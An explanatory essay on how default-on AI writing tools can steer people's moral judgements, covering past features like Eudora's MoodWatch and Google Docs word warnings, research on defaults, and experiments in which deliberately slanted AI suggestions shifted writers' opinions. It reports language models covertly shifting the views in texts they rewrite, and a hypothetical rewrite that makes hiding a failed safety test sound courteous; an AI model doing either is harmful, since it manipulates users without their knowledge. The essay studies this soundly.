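# Moral nudging by default AI writing tools and its effect on human values

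## What is moral nudging by a writing tool, and where does it already happen?

Writing tools are the parts of word processors, email programs and phone keyboards that check, complete or rewrite what a person types. For most of their history they dealt with spelling and grammar. Current ones often run on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and write more of it. Such a model can finish a sentence, change its tone or comment on its content, so it can affect which moral judgements appear in the text.

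Companies ship some of these features switched on by default, meaning they run unless the user turns them off. Many people never change a default, so it can bring a feature to millions of users who did not ask for it. A default is one kind of nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without forbidding any option or changing their incentives much. Another is grey text ahead of the cursor, which the writer can accept with one key press or ignore by typing on.

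A moral norm is a rule about right and wrong that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow, such as the rule against deceiving a customer. People state, bend and argue over such rules largely in words, often in ordinary work email. Moral nudging by a writing tool means steering which moral judgements or morally loaded words a person expresses, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition covers only what people express, since someone may accept a softer word without changing their mind.

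If such steering became routine, people might hold fewer distinct moral norms and lose practice at judging moral questions for themselves. A handful of companies might also set moral standards for everyone who uses their tools. Nobody has yet run a long study of a default tool that flags ethically questionable phrasing. The existing evidence concerns other tools, so its relevance depends on what each kind of tool does to a text.

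### One email, four kinds of steering

Suppose a sales manager at a firm that makes industrial valves writes this to a colleague:

> The new valve failed one of its six pressure tests. The customer signs on Friday, so leave that test out of the summary for now. If the old man in quality makes a fuss, remind him his contract is up in March.

The email hides a safety result from a customer and threatens a colleague's job. It also contains a mild insult about age, which is less serious than either.

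A flag is a mark or message telling the writer that a word or sentence may be objectionable. A checker that works from a list of words might underline "old man" and suggest "the engineer". It would not flag the missing test or the threat, because every word in those sentences is ordinary. A large language model could in principle flag those too, with a note that the customer may be misled about the valve. A flag leaves the text unchanged until the writer acts, and the writer can see the flag.

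An inline suggestion is text offered at the cursor that the writer can accept with a key press, so it can steer the writer before they have finished the sentence. Suppose the manager has typed "The customer signs on Friday, so". The grey text might continue with "let's send them the full results before then" or "let's keep this between us for now". Both are plausible office English and neither looks like a moral comment, but the first makes honesty the easiest thing to write, while the second does the same for concealment.

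With a rewrite, the manager finishes the draft and asks for a more professional version. The tool might return this: "One of the six pressure tests needs further review. Ahead of Friday's signing, please focus the summary on confirmed results. If Quality raises concerns, kindly remind them of the upcoming contract timeline." This version removes the insult but keeps the concealment and the threat, in language that makes both harder to notice. A different model, or the same one on another day, might add a promise to tell the customer after the signing, which changes what the manager has committed the firm to.

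The tool can also refuse to help leave out a failed safety test, perhaps offering instead to draft a note that discloses it. The manager can still type the email by hand, but this is less convenient.

Writers can see that a flag or refusal is a judgement, and can dismiss it if they disagree. Suggestions and rewrites are presented as help with wording, so a writer in a hurry may accept one without noticing that they have also accepted a moral choice.

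### Steering that companies announce and steering that nobody planned

Some moral nudging is a named product feature that has a help page and can be turned off. The company tells users that the software will comment on offensive or biased wording, so they can judge the feature knowing what it is meant to do. By contrast, the valve rewrite above could have happened without anyone at the software company deciding that threats should sound courteous. The model learned what professional email looks like, and such email is often evasive.

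Current models do steer opinions in this unplanned way. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on contested topics and asked for drafts or improved versions. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user input, told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models shifted the texts anyway, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. In a few cases they refused because the original was offensive. Automatic classifiers scored the opinions, and no real user chose whether to post the results. The study therefore shows a shift in the text offered to users, which is a necessary step towards a shift in what people publish.

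The line between planned and unplanned nudging is not always clear. When Microsoft added whole-sentence rewriting to Word, its researchers drew up a block list of words that carried a higher risk of causing offence, and Word withheld any rewrite that contained one. Microsoft described the list openly in *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive*, but a person using the feature would see only the remaining suggestions, with no sign that any had been withheld. The list was both a sensible precaution against slurs and a moral filter on a tool whose stated purpose was fluency.

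### From chilli peppers to purple underlines

Software that warns users about inappropriate wording is older than large language models. In September 2000, Qualcomm released version 5.0 of Eudora, then a popular email program, with a feature called MoodWatch that scanned incoming and outgoing messages for heated or offensive language and rated them with one to three red chilli peppers. One pepper came with the warning "Better hope you know the person", and three came with a warning that the message might get the sender's keyboard "washed out with soap" (News On 6, 2000). Users could still send the message with a click. Qualcomm's marketing director said that some users appreciated the feature and others had disabled it immediately.

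The feature was on by default, at least in the copy that the writer Peter Sussman downloaded and tested for Salon's *How stupid can an e-mail program be?* (2000). Unticking a box stopped the warnings on outgoing mail, but peppers still appeared beside incoming messages. A neighbour's note about property taxes got one pepper, and a dictionary mailing on the word "coxcomb" got three. When Sussman tested racial epithets, some got the top rating and others got no peppers.

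David Kaufer, an English professor at Carnegie Mellon University, built the original word list as a summer job from posts to alt.flame, an online forum where people traded insults as a kind of public performance. In *Inventory / $@#%*!!!*, an interview with the magazine *Cabinet* (Kastner and Kaufer, 2004), he said the aim was to make senders aware of how a phrase might strike a reader, so that they could revise it or send it knowingly. Many users assumed it was meant to do more. A law professor received a pepper for writing that an author's view "masquerades as" another, and was furious, believing that the computer was advising against sending the email. Kaufer had some sympathy, and told the magazine he had "serious ethical reservations about any machine that tries to evaluate a human communication".

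Other users were relaxed about it. In *Eudora's Mood Watch*, McChesney-Young (2003) compared the feature to a Jiminy Cricket that one could shut in a soundproof jar, and recalled that the Mac version only showed doubtful words in dark red by default. When developers on Mozilla's bug tracker later discussed whether Eudora's successor should have MoodWatch, most were against it. One argued that a computer could not help people who were unable to manage the emotions in their own emails. MoodWatch checked for bad manners more than bad ethics, so it might well have given the valve email no chili peppers, since the email contains no swearing.

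Microsoft came closer to moral questions in March 2020, when it added inclusive-language checks to Editor, the proofreading component of Word. UW Stout's *Inclusive Language Checker (MS Word)* (2020), a university help page, shows seven boxes that a user could tick. Three covered prejudice about gender, prejudice about sexuality, and words that specify a gender unnecessarily. The other four covered race, culture, ethnic slurs and age.

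If a user ticked a box, Word underlined certain terms in purple and suggested replacements, such as "postal worker" for "postman" or "expert" for "master". Microsoft hired native speakers and linguists for 20 languages to advise on which critiques a given market might not welcome.

These checks were off by default. Microsoft presented them as opt-in at launch, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft Office's 'Woke' Spellchecker Is Perfectly Fine* confirmed this when British newspapers drew wider attention to the feature. Gizmodo thought Microsoft was too timid and wanted the checks on by default, with an option for objectors to turn them off. Office Watch, a newsletter for Office users, pointed out that the options were far down a long list of grammar settings, so most people never saw them. That probably explains why a feature with such contentious categories caused little controversy for nearly two years.

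Google made the opposite choice when it announced five kinds of writing suggestion for Google Docs on 31 March 2022 (Google, 2022). Three concerned style: livelier word choice, the active voice and concision. The other two were "inclusive language", which proposed replacements, and "word warnings", which prompted writers to reconsider potentially inappropriate words. All five were on by default in the business and education editions that received them, though users could switch them off and Google promised administrators the same control. Some education editions got word warnings but not the inclusive-language suggestions.

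Within weeks, journalists were testing the feature on famous texts. The fullest account is Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022). One reporter typed "landlord" and received a warning that suggested "property owner" or "proprietor" instead. The feature also suggested changing John F. Kennedy's "for all mankind" to "for all humankind". The name of Vice's own technology site, Motherboard, triggered a notice that some words "may not be inclusive to all readers". The feature flagged nothing when the staff pasted in an interview with the former Klan leader David Duke, who used the N-word and talked about hunting Black people.

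These cases were hand-picked by people looking for failures, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that the feature reacted to the form of individual words, as MoodWatch had 22 years earlier, and missed a text whose moral content would be obvious to any human reader. Probably nobody at Google decided that "landlord" was objectionable. A spokesperson told Vice that the suggestions came from language models that learn from millions of common phrases and can therefore "reflect some human cognitive biases". Although Google announced the feature, it seems to have steered writers in some ways the company hadn't planned.

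On 25 April 2022, a Google spokesperson told The Washington Times (2022) that the company had paused the inclusive-language suggestions because of concerns that they could "over or undercorrect certain phrases". On 20 May, Google paused the rollout of all five features, citing performance, but left them running for people already enrolled in an early test. Google's notice has no later entry.

Commentators on the episode disagreed about whether a suggestion that users can dismiss does any harm. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Washington Times that the real problem arises when institutions require particular words, and that Google was only suggesting them. Allen Mendenhall, an associate dean at Troy University's business school, worried that the software would run ahead of the normal evolution of language. Zimmerman is right that users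 could still write "landlord", but what Mendenhall feared could happen without compulsion if enough people accepted the suggestion. How many would accept it is a question about behaviour that argument alone can't settle.

Employers also use software that looks for misconduct in staff messages. Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance, for example, lets an organisation scan email and chat for harassment or threats and sends possible matches to a human reviewer. Such software judges wording on moral grounds, and it might catch the threat in the valve email, but it checks messages after they are sent and reports to the employer. Someone who knows about the scanning may write more carefully, but the pressure comes from the prospect of discipline, which is a real penalty. This is therefore monitoring rather than nudging, and we could learn little from it about the effect of a purple underline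 that only the writer can see.

### What is on by default in late 2026

Google and Microsoft now turn on some writing features by default. Those with documented settings draft and polish text. According to the companies' descriptions, none of them flags a sentence as ethically doubtful.

The largest recent change is in Gmail, where Google (2026) began extending "Help me write" to all Workspace users aged 18 or older on 10 November 2026. Workspace is Google's suite for companies and schools, and the feature was already available to certain editions of it and to consumer accounts. "Help me write" writes a complete email from a short prompt or refines an existing draft. It is on by default, and users and administrators can turn it off. Google does not mention any check on the ethics of what people write in its announcement.

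"Help me write" is on by default in a weaker sense than the Google Docs suggestions were in 2022. Those suggestions appeared as purple underlines while people typed, whether or not they wanted them. "Help me write" generates text only when the user prompts it. Its influence depends on how often people use it and how closely they read the output.

Opting out is harder than the announcement implies. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found no single switch for Gemini, the AI model behind the feature. One way to disable it is to turn off Gmail's "smart features" altogether, which also removes suggested text, suggested replies and the sorting of mail into tabs. A nudge is supposed to leave the alternatives easy to choose. Users can easily ignore "Help me write", but removing it this way means giving up several conveniences that existed long before it.

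Microsoft has pulled back from unrequested suggestions. From 1 July 2025, it turned off text predictions, the grey words that appear ahead of the cursor, by default in the new Outlook for Windows and Outlook on the web, according to Microsoft's *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (2025). In September 2026 it announced the same change for Word and the older versions of Outlook. The company cited customer feedback that people generally prefer to type their own text, according to Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook*. The announcement did not make clear whether the change would apply to existing installations or only new ones.

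Microsoft, by contrast, has moved from suggesting rewrites in Word towards making them directly. It retired Word's older sentence-by-sentence rewrite suggestions after 1 October 2025 and directed users to Copilot, its AI assistant, which can use context when rewriting text (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's February 2026 product roadmap entry, *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word*, describes a chat mode in which Copilot changes the document directly. Users can review and reverse every edit, or turn the mode off. In this mode, someone who once compared three alternative sentences would instead check changes already made to the document.

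Editor remains in Word and Outlook, where it can check clarity, conciseness and formality as well as spelling, and users choose which issues it marks. These style checks can affect how people treat one another. In *There needs to be a way to disable the Editor for Outlook*, a complaint on Microsoft's user forum, hk2 (2026) objected that people writing to someone they know already understand their rapport and how formal to be. A conciseness check may also suggest cutting a sentence that the writer included out of kindness.

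On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn announced that it was removing its rewriting tool, "enhance your post", and replacing it with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). Tsirtsis and colleagues report that the older tool had been in active use for more than two years, and Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* notes that LinkedIn had once promoted its rewrite button on every post. The company said it was concerned about inauthentic, low-quality writing, and nothing in its explanation suggests that it was worried about shifting people's opinions.

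It is less certain that two other widely used products fit the pattern. Apple's Writing Tools, introduced in 2024, proofread, rewrite or summarise text when a user asks. Grammarly, which works inside other programs, has offered suggestions about insensitive language alongside its grammar checks. It would be an exception to the pattern if those suggestions are on by default for new users.

In Gmail at the end of 2026, probably nothing happens to the valve email unless the manager asks for help. If the manager does ask, Gmail may return a smoother version of the same instruction, add an honest sentence, or refuse. Experiments on suggestions and rewriting are therefore relevant to tools people already have. A company could also ship a default ethics flag now, as Google did for a few weeks in 2022, and experiments on warnings are relevant to that.

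## How strongly do defaults shape what people do?

A writing tool can only affect the wording of people who have it switched on, so its reach depends heavily on whether it is on by default. Behavioural scientists have measured the effect of defaults for decades, mostly in decisions about pensions, purchases and organ donation. Their results are a fair guide to whether people will leave a writing feature on, but a poorer guide to whether people will take its advice.

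### Why people leave a default alone

Psychologists usually give three reasons why people stick with defaults. First, keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it may mean hunting through menus. Second, people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Third, people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives against it. Because losses weigh on them more than equal gains, any change feels like a loss.

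All three favour a feature that is on by default. A user who dislikes it has to find the setting to turn it off, may assume the company had good reasons for turning it on, and may come to see it as part of the program. Some companies go further than a nudge. *Imposing AI*, a 2025 study of how apps push AI features, describes how the sports app Strava introduced AI comments on workouts that users could not turn off.

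With a flag, effort and the reference point both favour the original wording. When a checker underlines "old man" in the valve email, the manager can keep the phrase by doing nothing, and it is the wording they started from. Only endorsement favours the change, and its effect depends on trust. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. The law professor who was furious at MoodWatch's chilli pepper was probably not inclined to take its advice.

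Text already on the screen has a stronger influence on what people write. Accepting a grey inline suggestion takes less effort than typing, but the words don't enter the document until the writer accepts them. If the tool edits the document directly, as Copilot now can in Word, the model's wording has three advantages: restoring the old sentence takes effort, the edit looks like a correction, and the writer judges any other version against the new one.

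Even a suggestion shown in grey text can become the starting point for what someone writes. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written with an assistant instructed to favour one side of an issue, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on it. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

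### Organ donation and the average default

The most famous evidence is a 2003 study in which Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when people had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when there was no default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort can explain little of the gap.

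Johnson and Goldstein also compared organ donor rates across European countries. In the four countries where people had to sign up as donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. In the seven that presumed consent, between 86% and almost 100% counted as donors because they had not objected. The rate was 12% in Germany and 99.98% in neighbouring Austria.

Actual donation differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of donors by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Families can object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and an organ still needs a matching recipient. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), also treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in transplant services. Having a writing feature switched on is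 similar to being on the donor register, because other decisions have to follow before anything changes.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 data sets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-out defaults with opt-in ones. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68), which is conventionally called medium-sized. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

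That average is a poor predictor for any single product. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked best in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. If so, people might also resist a default that touches on morals, but both the explanation and its extension to morals are guesses.

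The team also had two coders rate how far each study's design drew on the three reasons. Defaults tended to have larger effects in studies that drew more on endorsement or the reference point, but not in those that drew more on effort. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions about effort, because few of the studies made opting out hard. Governments sometimes make it hard. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

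In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments and found that defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. People write much of their email in a hurry, which should make them more susceptible to defaults.

### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are a kind of nudge, and researchers disagree sharply about the average effect of nudges. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Critics replied that publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes rather than failures, had inflated the figure. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this bias statistically and got d = 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

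The correction removed nearly all of the average effect for two kinds of nudge. The average fell from 0.25 to zero for nudges that provide information, and from 0.22 to 0.01 for those that assist a decision, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but with a range from zero to 0.43, and the paper described the evidence as undecided. A flag is mostly information or a reminder, so it most resembles the nudges for which the case against an average effect is strongest.

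Some nudges might work even if the average effect is near zero, as Maier and colleagues themselves noted. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrections assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The same data would also fit a pattern in which most nudges do almost nothing, a few have large effects and hardly any backfire.

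Replication Index's analysis of only the positive results gives an average effect of d = 0.37 after correction. This supports the view that some published successes are real, but it doesn't show how well a new nudge will work, because it leaves out the nudges that failed. The debate continues with Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), who reach the same sceptical conclusion about behavioural interventions against climate change in a paper whose title begins *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

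For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the results of every trial, published or not, that two American "nudge units" had run. These units apply behavioural science to government services. Across 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar academic papers. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

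But their main analysis left out default changes, which the units had tested in only one trial. The 1.4-point figure comes from letters, emails and reminders, so it is a better guide to the effect of flags than of settings. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their average for defaults, though they caution that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults are probably among the stronger nudges, with a typical effect somewhat below the published 27 points.

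### Defaults in software

The most informative software experiment is about search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 desktop internet users, nearly all of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked some of the Google users to choose a default search engine, only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing, so most people were evidently not using Google against their wishes.

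The researchers offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. They could switch back after the two days, but 66% of those who had accepted were still using Bing after a week, and 46% after two months. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching search engines took negligible effort and that about a third of users weren't paying attention. People may therefore leave on a feature they don't want, even when it is easy to turn off. However, a flag draws attention every time it appears, so annoyed writers would probably remember to disable it sooner than they would remember to change a search engine.

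There is similar but less rigorous evidence on AI settings. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among those who used chatbots at least weekly, 74.8% said they did not change the default tone of the replies, though some of them may like that tone. The respondents came from an online panel and most rated their digital skills highly, so the wider public may change settings even less.

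Most participants in *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of the records that online services keep about their users, had also not changed the default settings. Software developers are more likely to change theirs. In a survey for *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 17.9% actively customised their AI tools and another 50% adjusted a few options, but 8.9% hadn't known that they could.

OpenAI's ChatGPT is a larger but messier example. Before August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, generally had to select it from a menu. GPT-5 then made the selection automatic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of users using reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people had used the old menu. The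 launch changed other things too, so the default may not account for the whole rise.

People with strong preferences do resist defaults. OpenAI withdrew its older model GPT-4o at the same launch and restored it after some paying users objected. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but the user total behind that figure appears to include people who no longer had the option.

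### A worked example with 1,000 writers

Suppose 1,000 people use a word processor that can flag ethically doubtful sentences. Suppose also that one in ten changes the default setting, whether it is on or off, and that everyone with the feature on gets ten flags a month. Then 900 people would see 9,000 flags a month if the feature were on by default, compared with 100 people seeing 1,000 flags if it were off.

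The number of sentences that change is the number of flags multiplied by the acceptance rate, which nobody has measured for a default ethics flag. A low guess is 1.4%, taken from the government trials. A high guess comes from *Think Before You Accept*, in which Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students AI suggestions for revising a data analysis proposal, some of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to choose between accepting and rejecting accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Those suggestions concerned coursework, where students may defer to a tool more readily than they would on a moral question.

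| Acceptance rate | Sentences changed per month, on by default | Sentences changed per month, off by default |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.4% (average effect in the government trials) | 126 | 14 |
| 20% (an arbitrary middle value) | 1,800 | 200 |
| 65% (flawed suggestions in the student experiment) | 5,850 | 650 |

The nine-to-one ratio between the columns comes from the assumption that one person in ten changes the setting. If one in four did, which is closer to the survey figure for chatbot tone, 750 people would see flags under one default and 250 under the other, a ratio of three to one. The gap would also shrink if people who switched the feature on themselves were more likely to follow it. With 65% acceptance among those volunteers and 20% among people who got the feature by default, the totals would be 650 and 1,800.

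The acceptance rate matters even more than the default here. Moving from the lowest rate to the highest multiplies the number of changed sentences by 46, so a flag that is on by default could reach nearly everyone and still change very little if users rarely accept its suggestions.

### Choices are not values

Nearly all of these figures count what people chose or left unchanged. An Austrian who never objected to organ donation may never have thought about it, and is not necessarily more generous than a German who never signed up. Many of the people who stayed with Bing said they hadn't meant to. Similarly, a manager who accepts "the engineer" in place of "old man" may only want to remove the underline.

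The search experiment offers one hint that a default can change opinions as well as behaviour. Allcott and colleagues paid a separate group of Google users to try Bing for two weeks. The users' rating of Bing's quality rose by 0.6 standard deviations, and a third of those who had switched kept it when asked to choose again without payment. They had learned that a product was better than they expected. The experiment did not test whether a default can convince people that a phrase is wrong, which is a different kind of change.

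## Do writing suggestions change what the writer believes?

Experiments suggest that writing suggestions can change what the writer believes, at least for a short time and when the suggestions lean heavily to one side. Researchers instructed AI assistants to favour one side of an issue, and people who wrote with them ended up closer to that side than people who wrote alone. The shifts were modest, and few of the writers noticed them.

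### The social media experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that writing suggestions can change what the writer believes. The researchers asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page made to look like Reddit. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which offered suggestions in grey text whenever they paused. About half of this group got suggestions in favour of social media, and the others got ones against it.

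The slant came from a hidden instruction that the researchers placed before each writer's text. In early trials this was not enough, because GPT-3's suggestions tended to agree with any writer who argued firmly for the other side. The researchers therefore added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. Ordinary assistants lack this second instruction, so they probably have less influence on writers who have already made up their minds.

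The researchers then had 500 other people judge which side each sentence in the posts took. Compared with unaided writers, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Convenience explains part of this effect. Participants earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, which made ready-made sentences tempting, and those who finished fastest showed the largest effect. But people who spent four to six minutes on their posts also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.34 standard deviations compared with 0.5 for the whole sample. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

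In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half the shift in the text. Text written with an assistant is therefore a poor measure of how far the assistant has changed the writer's mind. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team later repeated the experiment on a different topic and again saw participants swayed.

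One weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because they worried that people would then stick to their answers. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the average difference is still good evidence, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. The researchers asked participants afterwards what they had believed before the task, and even those answers differed slightly depending on which assistant they had used.

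### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

The same research group addressed this problem in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total and registered their plans in advance.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without help. The survey afterwards also covered unrelated topics, to make it harder to guess the study's purpose.

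On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than the unaided group. A score of 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average difference of half a point could mean that half the group moved one full point, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes, or that a few people moved much further.

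The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. They were not a random sample, since they chose to ignore the assistant. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions than those who agreed. If the same was true here, the participants who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position than average, which makes their shift more striking. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, concluded that seeing the suggestions "may be enough" to change people's attitudes.

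The fixed list tested the simplest explanation, that people learned something new. It moved opinions less than the live suggestions did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues take this as evidence that part of the influence comes from people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, they said only that the added information did not fully explain the effect. The earlier wording seems safer, because the live group may just have paid more attention to the arguments. People read the list before they started, whereas the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, each continuing the current sentence.

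In the other experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards the suggested position, while those who wrote alone did not. This is the best evidence so far that suggestions can change what a particular person reports believing.

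### Few people noticed, and warnings did not help

In the social media experiment, 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions in the later study said the same about theirs.

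People were no better at noticing the effect on themselves. In the social media experiment, about a third of those who agreed with the assistant said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those who disagreed. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, told Waldron that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to reduce the assistant's influence, because warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the experiment with four topics, they told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither message made a measurable difference. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

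The 1,097 participants were spread over several conditions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warning. A general warning doesn't identify which sentence is slanted or what it leaves out, so a writer who finds each suggestion reasonable has no obvious reason to apply the warning to any of them. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might work better if it appeared alongside the biased suggestion. For now, companies should not assume that mentioning possible bias on a help page protects their users.

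### From reading a suggestion to defending it

To find out what happens while people write, Bhat and colleagues showed 19 interviewees replays of their writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking at each point. The 1,291 logged sessions came from the social media experiment, so they add detail to that experiment but do not independently confirm its findings.

The process starts when the writer pauses, which people ordinarily do to search their memory for a point or plan the next sentence. The assistant interrupted these pauses with a suggestion after a second or two. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." That participant began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

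The logs support this account. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimate that ordinary pauses would account for only 72 of those seconds, and that writers spent at least the other 40 or so reading and judging suggestions.

Participants judged suggestions by whether they agreed with them, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have made the point themselves. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others accepted anything that didn't contradict their argument. Some took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. Two said that after about four sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading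 them to the end.

People then made the accepted text their own by replacing formal words, cutting a phrase or adding an example from their own lives. One writer accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt it needed a reason, and added one from personal experience. Such edits usually kept the assistant's main idea. Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion, which has found that people are more influenced by arguments they produce themselves than by those they hear from others.

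Suppose the manager writing the valve email sees the grey text "let's keep this between us for now". The manager had been wondering what to tell the customer, but now only has to decide whether the suggestion sounds reasonable. It does, so the manager accepts it and adds an excuse the assistant hadn't suggested, that the sixth test is stricter than the industry standard anyway.

Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. Two participants who disliked the suggestions wrote counterarguments, so they stayed on the topic the assistant had raised.

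To measure this influence on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and staying in touch with friends. The more often an assistant suggested a topic, the more people wrote about it. The frequency of suggestions statistically explained 85% of the variation in how much people wrote about each topic (R² = 0.85). When the researchers counted only words people typed themselves, the figure was still 51%.

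They also found that the odds of a topic appearing in an essay were 3.97 times as high for people who had seen at least one suggestion on it as for people who had seen none. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would have raised a topic without a suggestion, these ratios mean that about 50% would raise it after seeing one, or about 29% counting only text they typed themselves. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it, 1.95 of them typed by the writer.

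These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. GPT-3 continued whatever people had written, so someone who had already started writing about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical assistant still wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. The logs are therefore good evidence that suggestions change what people write about, but they contain no opinions. The claim that suggestions also change beliefs rests on the survey results and on theory.

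### Why would writing something change a belief?

New information probably explains part of the shift, but the weaker effect of the fixed list suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether participants deferred to the assistant because they thought it was knowledgeable. Most did rate it as knowledgeable, even when they disagreed with it, but their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

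Williams-Ceci mentioned three other possibilities to Dolan, all from older research on how behaviour affects attitudes. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Someone who opposes standardised testing and has just written in favour of it can relieve the discomfort by deciding that testing is not so bad.

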